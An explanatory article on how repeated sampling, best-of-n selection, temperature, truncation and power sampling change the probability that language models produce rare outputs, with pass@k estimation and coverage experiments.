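# How repeated sampling and best-of-n selection turn improbable model outputs into reliable behavior

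## Imitation learners, random sampling and very small probabilities

Repeated sampling means drawing many outputs from a generative model for the same prompt. Best-of-n selection adds a selector, which scores the n outputs and returns the one with the highest score. The selector may be a proof checker, unit tests, a reward model (a second model that grades outputs), a vote among the outputs, or a person. Together, sampling and selection can turn an output that a model produces once in ten thousand attempts into one that a system returns nearly every time. How well this works depends on the output's original probability, which in a language model can range from near certainty to far below one in $10^{100}$.

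Most work on the subject concerns imitation learners, or imitators. An imitator is a model that developers train to predict what its demonstrators would do or write, and then run by sampling from its predictions. The demonstrators are the people or systems whose recorded behavior is the training data. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) defines both imitators and demonstrators as policies, meaning rules for picking an action given everything that has happened so far. For a language model, the action is the next piece of text. A language model that has completed only its first stage of training is close to a pure imitator of the people who wrote its training text, but commercial products usually are not. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all the leading language models of the time as products of reinforcement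 learning (training by reward), with a penalty that keeps them close to a purely predictive base model.

### Drawing an output token by token

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In practice, the model predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a context, it returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers adjust the model's parameters to raise the probability it gives to each token that actually comes next in a very large body of text. Specifically, they try to maximize the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities, the objective that Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) analyze in *The Coverage Principle*. The loss is the negative of this sum. With base-2 logarithms, a token given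 probability 1/2 adds one bit to the loss, a token given 1/1,024 adds ten, and a token given zero would make the loss infinite.

To produce text, the system draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the model again. Models of this type are called autoregressive. In Jurafsky and Martin's example the context is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Suppose the draw falls on "all". With the longer context the model now gives "the" 0.77, so the chance of continuing with "all the" was 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Longer outputs work the same way. For a prompt $x$ and an output $y$ of $T$ tokens,

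$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The last of these tokens is a special marker that ends the text. In *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) prove that in a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, the probabilities of all finite texts add up to one. This does not hold for every network. One small recurrent network in the same paper gives finite texts a total probability of only about 0.70, and the rest goes to texts that never end.

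A product of many factors below one shrinks quickly. If every token of a 500-token answer has probability 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about $10^{-23}$. Yet a system that samples from such a model routinely produces outputs about this improbable, because it must produce some output. The probability of one exact text is therefore a poor guide to what a model tends to do.

### A behavior is a set of outputs

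Users seldom care about the exact text. They care whether the proof is correct or the program runs. A behavior is a set of outputs that count as the same act, such as all correct proofs of a theorem, and its probability is the sum over the set:

$$P(B \mid x) = \sum_{y \in B} P(y \mid x)$$

This sum can be many orders of magnitude larger than any of its terms. For example, a proof might have 40 places where either of two phrasings would do, and a model might split its probability evenly at each. There are then $2^{40}$ versions, about a trillion. If each has probability $2^{-55}$ (roughly $3 \times 10^{-17}$), nobody will ever draw a version chosen in advance. But the probability that a sample is one of these versions is $2^{40} \times 2^{-55} = 2^{-15}$, or about one in 33,000.

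Researchers first encountered this in multiple-choice tests. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, pointed out that "computer" and "PC" can express the same answer but compete for the same finite probability, which lowers the score of whichever one is listed. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) formalizes this with a set of synonyms for each answer. For example, "whirlpool bath", "bath" and "bathtub" belong to the same set. A model can place more total probability on the correct concept than on any wrong one and still fail the question, because the test scores only one string per concept.

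The same problem leads safety tests to underestimate risk. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, study the probability that a given query draws harmful instructions out of a model. In most of their misuse experiments, they computed the probability of one specific harmful sentence, or of a keyword within it, because this takes only a single pass through the model. But the single-sentence measure misses equally correct sentences, such as one that lists the same ingredients in the opposite order. So in a smaller experiment they sampled 100 outputs per query (500 where successes were scarce) and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. This comes closer to the probability of the behavior but takes much more computation, and it is still a proxy because a keyword can also appear in a refusal.

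The rest of the mathematics depends on the per-sample probability, $p$, which is the chance that one output, drawn for a stated prompt at stated decoding settings, shows the behavior. Decoding settings are the rules for sampling an output from the model's predictions. All the arithmetic here assumes the simplest rule, which is to draw each token with exactly the probability that the model gives it.

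### Support, usable probability and reliable return

"The model can do it" may mean at least three things. It may mean only that the behavior is in the model's support, the set of outputs with probability above zero. It may mean that $p$ is large enough for the behavior to turn up within a practical number of samples. Or it may mean that the deployed system (the model with its decoding settings, sample budget and selector) returns the behavior reliably. Much of the disagreement about imitators comes from people switching between these meanings without noticing.

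Knowing that a text is in a language model's support, meaning that the model gives it nonzero probability, is almost useless because nearly every text is. The last step of the model, the softmax, turns the network's raw score $z_i$ for each token into the probability $e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. An exponential is always positive, so every token has a positive probability in every context, however little evidence for it the training data contain, and so does every finite text. (Exact zeros can still arise from rounding, or from truncation, a decoding setting that discards the least likely tokens.) Simpler estimators can give exactly zero without either. Chen and colleagues give the example of estimating the probability of a rare yes-or-no event by its frequency in the data, which yields zero if the data contain no instance.

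*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) notes that with unlimited samples, any model that gives every sequence a non-zero probability would eventually solve every problem. The title alludes to the monkeys at typewriters, which illustrate how long "eventually" can be. A typist who picks each token uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 has the same support as the best language model with that vocabulary, but the typist's chance of hitting a given 20-token string is $50{,}000^{-20}$, about $10^{-94}$. A billion attempts per second since the Big Bang would total about $4 \times 10^{26}$, far too few to make success likely.

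Whether a probability is large enough to use has to be measured, and it varies between tasks even for one family of models. Brown and colleagues tested Pythia, a set of older open models. On MATH, a collection of mathematics word problems, the version with 160 million parameters solved 0.27% of problems with one sample, and 57% when one correct sample in 10,000 was enough. On CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming problems, none of the Pythia models, which had up to 12 billion parameters, solved any problem in 10,000 samples, even though correct programs had a nonzero probability. The researchers suspect that Pythia had seen too little code in training. The definition of the behavior probably matters too. A MATH sample counted as correct if its final answer was right, whatever the reasoning, so some of the 57% may be lucky guesses. Guessing helps much less with a program, which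 has to pass its tests.

For any one problem, those 10,000 failures make it unlikely that $p$ is above about 3 in 10,000, but they set no lower limit. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, observe that once a probability is far below $1/n$, $n$ samples nearly always produce zero successes, so sampling cannot distinguish $10^{-10}$ from $10^{-20}$. In their setting the randomness comes from the prompts, with a fixed rule for choosing the output, but the statistical point is the same. A follow-up, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), works with events whose probabilities are between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$ and treats plain sampling as infeasible over that whole range. One can compute the probability of a single text by multiplying its token probabilities, but nobody can directly compute the sum over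 a large set of texts.

Even when a correct answer is probable enough to turn up in repeated sampling, the system may not reliably return it. Brown and colleagues separate coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sample is correct, from precision, the ability to pick out the correct sample. Proof checkers and unit tests mostly solve the problem of picking it out. On mathematics problems without such a checker, selection by majority vote or reward model stopped improving within the first several hundred samples, while coverage kept rising.

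### Improbability in bits

Negative powers of ten are hard to compare by eye, so it is more convenient to measure improbability in bits, as $\log_2(1/p)$. A behavior at 1 bit appears in half of all samples, and each further bit halves its frequency. The first success takes $1/p$ samples on average, so a behavior at $b$ bits takes about $2^b$ samples to appear.

Real sample budgets are rather small on this scale, where the typist's 20-token string is at 312 bits. Ten thousand samples, the budget in most of Brown and colleagues' experiments, correspond to about 13 bits. A million samples, the number per problem that the same paper reports for the competitive programming system AlphaCode, correspond to about 20 bits, and a billion to about 30. Jones and colleagues put the traffic of deployed models at billions of queries a day, so a behavior at 30 bits on a typical query should occur somewhere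 on most days, even if nobody is sampling for it on purpose.

Going from ten thousand samples to a billion takes 100,000 times as much computation and gains less than 17 bits. Training can gain far more. If a trained model gives that same 20-token string an average of one bit per token, the total is 20 bits instead of 312, and a million samples will probably be enough to find it. Repeated sampling is practical only because the imitator has already learned most of what its demonstrators would write.

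Repeated sampling can fail on long answers, however, because small errors at each token compound. Suppose a model gives each token of an answer about 93% of the probability that the demonstrators give it, a shortfall of 0.1 bit that hardly anyone would notice at a single token. Over 500 tokens the shortfall grows to 50 bits. The model is then about $10^{15}$ times less likely than the demonstrators to give the answer, which is too large a gap for any feasible sampling budget to make up.

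This calculation holds for a single text that the model underrates all the way through, and it doesn't apply to every long answer. Some of the missing probability may have gone to other wordings of the same answer, in which case the behavior loses much less probability than the text does. Long outputs also did better than the calculation suggests in an experiment by Chen and colleagues, who trained models on a graph reasoning task with outputs of several lengths. The KL divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution is from the data's, grew in proportion to length. But the share of the data's outputs that the model underrated by a factor of N or more did not grow with length, and best-of-n sampling still succeeded. Both findings can hold because the KL divergence is an average of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, and a minority of badly underrated outputs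 can account for much of that average. The task was synthetic, so how far the result applies to ordinary prose or long proofs is an open question.

### The ceiling argument

According to the human-level ceiling argument, an imitator of humans will not do what no human demonstrator could or would do, because that would be a bad imitation, and training penalizes bad imitations.

An imitation learner might be limited to what humans could do, or to what they would do. The first claim is about ability, and implies that a model that learned mathematics from people will not prove theorems that are beyond all of them. The second is about conduct, and Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue for it in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They write that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would accept human extinction, so an imitator that did both would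 be easy to tell apart from any human. They contrast imitators with systems that developers train "to be as competent as possible". Either claim could be true without the other, since a model might stay within human ability but do things its demonstrators would have refused to do, or have superhuman skill and still behave decently.

Both claims are about the distribution over outputs that the imitator has learned, but people who use a deployed system get what is left after sampling and selection. Suppose a group of mathematicians finds a certain proof in one attempt out of a million. An imitator that matches them exactly also produces it once in a million samples on average, which is about 20 bits of surprisal. With three million samples and a proof checker, the system returns the proof about 95% of the time. None of the mathematicians can do that, although the imitation is perfect. The same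 arithmetic applies to an act that the demonstrators commit once in a million occasions, if the selector happens to favor it. So the argument may be sound for the model and still fail for the deployed system, depending on how much the decoding settings, the sample budget and the selector can change.

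## Temperature and truncation: settings that change the probabilities before any selection

Most systems that generate text adjust a language model's probabilities at each token before sampling, using a temperature, a truncation rule or both. Even without a selector, either setting can change the per-sample probability of a behavior by many orders of magnitude, and truncation can reduce it to zero.

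### Temperature

Temperature, written $\tau$, controls how unequal the token probabilities are. The system raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

$$P_\tau(v \mid c) = \frac{P(v \mid c)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{u} P(u \mid c)^{1/\tau}}$$

Here $v$ is a candidate token, $c$ is the context, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. A temperature of $\tau = 1$ leaves the distribution unchanged. Lower temperatures sharpen it, and as $\tau$ approaches zero the system picks the most likely token every time (greedy decoding). Temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution.

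Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. At temperature 0.5, the system squares them and rescales, which gives about 0.990, 0.010 and 0.0001. At temperature 2, it takes their square roots and rescales, which gives about 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07.

These changes multiply over an answer. If a behavior needs the 1% token at three separate places, and everything else in the answer is certain, it appears in one sample in a million (about 20 bits). At temperature 0.5 it appears in one sample in 550 billion (39 bits), and at temperature 2 in about one in 2,500 (11 bits).

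A high temperature makes rare behaviors easier to reach, but it also lowers the chance of drawing the common tokens that the rest of the answer needs. Wherever the answer needs the 90% token, temperature 2 lowers the chance of drawing it to 70%, a loss of about a third of a bit. Twenty-five such tokens are enough to cancel the gain at the three rare ones. In *Turning Up the Heat*, Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) measured how temperature affects accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems solved in written steps. Mistral 7B, a small open model, got 29.6% right at temperature 0.7, 17.5% at temperature 1 and none at 1.5.

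### Truncation and the noisy tail

Truncation sets the probability of some tokens to zero and rescales the rest. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most likely tokens. Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold such as 0.95. (The "p" in the name is this threshold, not the per-sample probability.) Min-p sampling, which Nguyen and colleagues proposed, keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's.

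In the example above, top-p at 0.95 keeps the first two tokens, whose probabilities sum to 0.99, and removes the third. Min-p with a fraction of 0.05 sets the cutoff at 0.045 and does the same. The rules give different results when the probability is spread over many tokens. If a thousand tokens are equally likely, top-k with $k = 50$ discards 950 of them, even though they are as likely as the 50 it keeps, while top-p at 0.95 discards 50 and min-p discards none.

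The order of temperature and truncation also affects which words can be selected. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a sentence about rainbows that ends with the refraction, reflection and dispersion of something. The model gives "light" a probability of 98.3% and "sunlight" 1.3%. A temperature of 3 changes these to 34.4% and 8.1%. Min-p with a fraction of 0.1 then sets the cutoff at 3.4%, which leaves only these two words, at 81% and 19%. If the software had truncated before applying the temperature, the cutoff would have been 9.8% and "sunlight" would have been removed.

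Min-p seems to limit the damage from high temperatures. On the same mathematics problems at temperature 1.5, Mistral 7B scored 18.4% with min-p and 0.7% with top-p, though top-p was slightly ahead at temperature 0.7. The evidence for the broader claim that people prefer text written with min-p is weaker. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025), a re-analysis of the paper's data, found that the human evaluation had left out a third of the scores it collected, all for a second baseline, basic sampling.

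Why should discarding tokens help at all, if the model learned its probabilities from real text? Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, suggest that part of the tail is noise. Because a zero probability can make the loss infinite, training pushes the model to put a little probability on everything. They describe the result as a mixture:

$$P(v \mid c) = \lambda_c \, P^*(v \mid c) + (1 - \lambda_c) \, Q(v \mid c)$$

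$P^*$ is the true distribution of human text, $Q$ is a nearly uniform smoothing distribution, and $\lambda_c$ is close to 1. On this view, truncation is an attempt to recover the support of $P^*$. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture is an idealization, but it explains why a little noise does so much harm. If smoothing accounts for 1% of the probability at each token, a 500-token answer has a 99% chance of containing at least one token drawn from it. One bad token also spoils the text that follows. Hewitt and colleagues demonstrated this with a simple model that predicts each word from the previous four. After it drew a word from the smoothing noise, the new context was one that had never appeared in its training data, and its output turned into gibberish.

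But nobody can observe where $P^*$ ends and $Q$ begins, so every truncation rule also removes some legitimate text. After the word "Donald", GPT-2 large (a language model from 2019) gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96. Top-p at 0.95 then keeps only "Trump", so a document that opens with "Donald" can't be about any other Donald. The 4% it removes is a lot of probability for a vocabulary of 50,000 entries. To keep plausible but less likely words, Hewitt and colleagues proposed cutting a token only if its probability is low both in absolute terms and relative to how spread out the distribution is. Human judges found the long documents this rule produced more plausible than those from top-p, by 53% to 40%.

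Truncation can thus reduce a behavior's per-sample probability to exactly zero, even when the model itself gives it a usable probability. No number of samples and no selector can then recover it. The probability falls to zero only if every output that counts as the behavior contains at least one token that truncation removes, so a behavior with many possible wordings often survives in some of them.

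A very rare behavior can also survive truncation intact. Top-p at 0.95 never removes a token with a probability above 0.05, because the other tokens cannot reach the threshold without it. An output that needs 30 successive tokens at 50% each has a probability of about one in a billion (30 bits), yet top-p keeps every one of those tokens. But a single required token at 1% (6.6 bits) may be enough to rule an output out. Truncation is therefore an unreliable way to suppress rare harmful behavior, and it can remove rare valuable behavior by accident. Hewitt and colleagues themselves write that it is very difficult to work out which kinds of sequences truncation disallows, and they warn that it may stop models from discussing topics and names that are already rare.

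### Outperforming the demonstrators at low temperature

An imitator can become better than any of the people it imitates when its temperature is low. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, start from a proof that plain imitation cannot achieve this under certain assumptions. There are $k$ experts, and for every input an expert chosen uniformly at random supplies the output. With unlimited data, a learner that minimizes the prediction loss ends up with the average of the experts' distributions, $\bar f = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i f_i$. Expected reward is linear in the distribution, so

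$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

An average cannot exceed its largest term, and the imitator is at best as good as the best expert.

Lowering the temperature is not a linear operation, which is how it gets around the proof. Zhang and colleagues show that all sufficiently low temperatures beat the best expert if, and only if, always choosing the most likely output of $\bar f$ would beat the best expert. Choosing the most likely output of an average amounts to a majority vote among the experts. (Their formal definition applies the temperature to the probabilities themselves instead of to their logarithms, but both versions settle on the most likely output as the temperature approaches zero.)

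Suppose that in some chess position three players each find the best move half the time, and otherwise each makes a different mistake. At temperature 1, a model that imitates the average of the three plays the best move with probability 1/2 and each mistake with probability 1/6. At temperature 0.5 it plays the best move 75% of the time, and near zero it almost always does. If all three players instead make the same mistake 60% of the time, temperature 0.5 cuts the chance of the best move from 40% to 31%, and near zero the model almost never plays it. Lowering the temperature therefore reduces mistakes that differ between players, but it can make a shared mistake more likely.

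The researchers tested this with 50-million-parameter transformers trained to predict the next character in records of human chess games from the website Lichess. They gave the models neither the board nor the rules. Each model trained only on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. The researchers then rated each model from 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three of its weaker settings. At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both played at a level of about 1500, well above everyone in their training data. At temperature 1, they did not exceed their caps.

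A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five samples, so the procedure included a little rejection sampling. That can hardly explain the result, because retries help much more at temperature 1 than at temperature 0.001, where the five samples are nearly identical. The improvement came from a small share of positions. The lower temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions.

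The model capped at 1500 did not surpass its players. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random errors. In common positions, the moves in the higher-rated data were indeed less varied, although three models are not much evidence for a pattern. Zhang and colleagues claim only that low temperature removes errors, and say they offer no evidence of solutions that a human expert could not devise.

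Sampling at low temperature is one of several ways a model can outperform the best demonstrator in its training data. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three, each of which requires something different from the training data. They tested all three on invented facts about fictional people and places, written up by simulated experts whose knowledge had gaps and errors.

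- **Skill denoising** is the majority vote. It needs experts who cover the same questions and whose errors are uncorrelated. When each of 100 experts knew only 20% of the facts correctly, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly under greedy decoding. At temperature 1 its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.
- **Skill selection** needs specialists who write mostly about what they know. Say a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 10% in the other's. If each writes 90% of the text on their own field, an imitator at temperature 1 is right 82% of the time over both fields, and either expert alone is right 50% of the time.
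- **Skill generalization** is for questions that no expert can answer, and it needs data with a shared structure and many examples of how to combine facts. After training on 80,000 two-step questions that a single expert could answer, a model answered 34% of those that required facts from two different experts, against 20% for a simple guessing rule. When it wrote out the intermediate step, it answered over 60%.

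Skill selection limits the impossibility proof, which assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer every question. In practice, people tend to write about subjects they know. So even at temperature 1, an imitator of human text may outperform each individual human over a broad enough range of subjects. Abreu and colleagues note that their framework doesn't cover the discovery of new skills.

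### Raising the probability of whole answers to a power

The chess models wrote each move character by character, so the temperature acted on characters, whereas the theory treats a move as a single output. In longer texts the difference matters more, because an early token can be likely in itself and still lead to a poor continuation. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, sharpen the distribution over whole answers instead. They raise the probability of each complete text to a power $\alpha$ greater than 1:

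$$\pi_\alpha(y \mid x) = \frac{P(y \mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'} P(y' \mid x)^\alpha}$$

It is tempting to think that a token temperature of $1/\alpha$ does the same thing, but Karan and Du prove that it does not. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, illustrate the difference with a model that has to add 2 and 2. The model begins with a guess 60% of the time and is then right in 55% of cases. Otherwise it begins with a plan and is right in 95% of cases. The four possible texts have these probabilities:

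| Text | Model | Temperature 0.25 | Power distribution, $\alpha = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, right answer | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Plan, wrong answer | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Guess, right answer | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Guess, wrong answer | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.14 |

Low temperature makes guessing even more likely, because guessing is already the more likely first token, and raises overall accuracy only from 71% to 74%. The power distribution raises it to 86%, because a plan leads to one very likely text, while a guess splits its probability between two texts. Ji and colleagues show that the power distribution always equals low-temperature sampling with one correction at each token. The correction multiplies a candidate token's weight by the sum of $p^\alpha$ over all possible continuations, where $p$ is the probability of each continuation.

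That sum has far too many terms to compute, so Karan and Du approximate the power distribution by repeated revision. Their program writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random position in the text so far, and rewrites everything from there to the end of the block. It then accepts the new version with a probability that depends mainly on how likely the new text is under the model compared with the old. After ten attempts it moves on to the next block. The procedure uses no answer key, checker or further training, but it generates almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

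They compared it with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage solved on MATH500 (500 competition mathematics problems) and HumanEval (164 programming tasks), with one final answer per problem.

| Model and test | Plain sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
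| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

For the two Qwen models, power sampling nearly matches reinforcement learning on mathematics and beats it on programming, which the training had not covered. The Phi comparison is less impressive than it looks, because training barely improved that model's mathematics and made its programming worse. In every row, low temperature alone, which requires no extra computation, provides between 60% and 80% of power sampling's improvement over plain sampling.

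Other researchers have since made the method faster. Ji and colleagues estimate the correction from short trial continuations and report speedups of up to about ten times. *Power-SMC* (2026) keeps a population of partial answers, weights each by its fit to the power distribution, and reports speedups of up to 17.6 times. But Talwar, Nemeth and Moss argue in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) that none of these methods samples from the power distribution at realistic budgets. In their tests of *Power-SMC*, 64 partial answers shrank to the equivalent of about eight within 64 tokens. They replaced its weighting with a cruder rule that keeps and copies the four most probable of 16 partial answers every 64 tokens. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, the cruder rule scored 70.0%, compared with 70.6% for *Power-SMC*, and it did slightly worse on a set of difficult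 science questions.

Talwar and colleagues also trained models to match the power distribution directly. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B improved to 78.4% on MATH500, the best result of any method they tried on it. Phi-3.5-mini did worse with this training than with *Power-SMC*. The untuned Qwen model collapsed into very short answers. A text's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so shorter texts tend to be more probable. If the power distribution favors very short answers, the earlier programs may have worked partly because they failed to match it.

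### The limit of sharpening

The power distribution also favors probable texts rather than probable behaviors. The earlier proof has $2^{40}$ wordings at $2^{-55}$ each, for a total probability of $2^{-15}$. If a wrong answer has only one wording, with probability $2^{-40}$, the model is 33 million times more likely to produce the proof. With $\alpha = 4$, the proof's wordings have a combined weight of $2^{40} \times 2^{-220} = 2^{-180}$ and the wrong answer has a weight of $2^{-160}$, so the wrong answer becomes a million times more likely than the proof.

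Sharpening does help when an output is the most probable text but is still rare because small risks of error add up over many tokens. If a 500-token solution needs a 99% token at every step, with a single alternative at 1%, the model writes it correctly in only 0.7% of samples at temperature 1, but in 95% at temperature 0.5. This may be why Talwar and colleagues found that mild sharpening, with $\alpha = 1.5$, increased the share of problems with at least one correct answer among many samples, while stronger sharpening reduced it.

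Lowering the temperature can make a solution rarer if it depends on an unlikely idea. For example, if the solution needs a token with 1% probability and the only alternative has 99%, a temperature of 0.5 makes it about a hundred times rarer. Ji and colleagues warn that power sampling could sharpen hazardous behavior as effectively as mathematics, but for the same reason, this applies mainly to hazardous behavior the model already tends towards in that context.

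Sharpening depends only on the probability that the model gives an answer. Two texts with equal probability remain equally probable under the power distribution at every exponent, even if one is a valid proof and the other contains an error. If a model finds a proof once in a million attempts because it needs an unusual step, lowering the temperature will usually make that proof harder to find.

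## Pass@k: the chance of at least one success in k attempts

Drawing more samples makes every behavior in the support easier to obtain, including a proof that depends on an unusual step. The gain is simple to calculate. If a sample shows the behavior with probability $p$, it fails to show it with probability $1-p$. When the samples are independent, the chance that $k$ of them all fail is $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of at least one success is

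$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

For small $p$, this is very close to $1-e^{-kp}$, which depends only on $kp$, the expected number of successes. If a behavior appears on average once in 10,000 samples, 100 samples have a 1% chance of containing it, 10,000 have a 63% chance, and 30,000 have a 95% chance. In general, $3/p$ samples are enough for a 95% chance and $4.6/p$ for 99%.

The formula assumes that all the samples come from the same model, prompt and decoding settings, and that no sample influences another. Under greedy decoding, every attempt gives the same output, so $p$ is either 0 or 1 and repeated attempts don't help. If the attempts use different prompts or models, each has its own success probability $p_j$, and the chance that they all fail is the product of $1-p_j$ over all attempts.

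Pass@k counts a problem as solved even if only one of thousands of attempts succeeds, which suits tasks where a proof checker can find that success. When a model must behave well every time, the relevant measure is the chance that all $k$ attempts succeed, $p^k$, which falls as $k$ grows. With $p = 0.9$ and ten attempts, at least one success is practically certain, but all ten succeed only 35% of the time. A model that misbehaves on average once in 10,000 occasions has only a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 occasions without misbehaving.

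### Estimating pass@k from a limited number of samples

In practice nobody knows $p$, so researchers draw $n$ samples for a task and count the successes, $c$. Substituting $c/n$ for $p$ in the formula gives an estimate that is too low on average. Suppose $p$ is 1/2, so that pass@2 is 75%, and a researcher draws two samples. A quarter of the time neither succeeds and the estimate is 0%, half the time one succeeds and the estimate is 75%, and a quarter of the time both succeed and the estimate is 100%. The average estimate is 62.5%.

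Mark Chen and colleagues introduced the standard remedy in 2021, for models that write code. Imagine picking $k$ of the $n$ samples at random. The chance that all $k$ are failures is the number of ways to choose $k$ of the $n-c$ failures, divided by the number of ways to choose any $k$ samples:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

With ten samples, two successes and $k = 3$, there are 56 ways to choose three failures and 120 ways to choose any three samples. The estimate is therefore $1 - 56/120$, or 53%, whereas the obvious method gives 49%. In the two-sample example, the estimate is 0% if both samples fail and 100% otherwise, which averages to the correct 75%. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) includes a short proof that the estimator is right on average for every $p$, provided $k$ is no larger than $n$. A benchmark's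 score is the mean of these estimates over its tasks.

When $k$ equals $n$, the estimate for a task is 100% if any sample succeeded and 0% otherwise. A pass@10,000 score based on 10,000 samples is therefore the share of tasks with at least one success. A task with $p$ = 1/10,000 counts as solved in 63% of repetitions of the experiment.

### Coverage experiments

Much later work on repeated sampling builds on *Large Language Monkeys*, in which Brown and colleagues measured coverage on five sets of tasks. These were 128 word problems from GSM8K, 128 from MATH, 130 mathematical statements to prove in Lean (a formal language whose checker accepts only valid proofs), 140 CodeContests problems, and the 300 real issues from software projects in SWE-bench Lite. The researchers drew 10,000 samples per problem on the first four sets and 250 on SWE-bench Lite, where each sample is a whole session of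 reading and editing a codebase.

Coverage rose on all five tasks. On CodeContests, Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, went from 0.02% with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000, a factor of more than 300, while Pythia stayed at zero. Repeated sampling raised DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct from 15.9% to 56% on SWE-bench Lite, where the best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. Repeated sampling could also be cheaper than using a better model. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for about $11 in total, while one attempt per issue with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39.

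The checkers were not perfect. For 34 of the 300 software issues, the same solution could pass the tests on one run and fail on another. Brown and colleagues used the majority result of 11 runs for these issues, and found similar results when they left these issues out. On CodeContests, the errors probably lowered the scores, since 35 of the 122 problems with Python reference solutions had "correct" solutions that failed the tests.

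All attempts at a problem used the same prompt and settings, so the pass@k formula applies directly. The settings varied between tasks, however. The temperature was 0.6 on CodeContests, with top-p at 0.95, and 1.6 on SWE-bench Lite, which the researchers chose after trying four temperatures on 50 of the issues. Many of the headline results come from DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct and the Llama-3-Instruct models, which were not pure imitators because they had been trained further to follow instructions. The paper's best evidence about pure imitators comes from the base models, including Gemma-2B on CodeContests and Pythia on MATH.

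Coverage results from 2025 and 2026 come mostly from models further from pure imitation, and the attempts are often not identical draws. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, maintains FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that it keeps unpublished. Its *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* started with 32 runs of GPT-5 and ruled out a "gold mine" of problems that the model would solve given 100 more chances. Epoch AI then pooled these runs with others it had accumulated, including 52 of various models and 16 of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. It estimated that even the coverage of this pool, which it calls "pass@the-kitchen-sink", would probably level off below 70%. That limit applies to the models of 2025. The pooled result also isn't a pass@k in the sense of the formula, because each model in the pool has its own chance of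 solving each problem.

Even a second attempt can make a substantial difference. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro on 48 problems from the hardest tier, one through the web app and one through Epoch AI's own software. Each run solved six problems, and together they solved eight, which Epoch AI reports as a pass@2 of 17%. GPT-5 Pro therefore solved only four problems (8%) in both runs. Some of the difference between the runs may be due to the software rather than chance.

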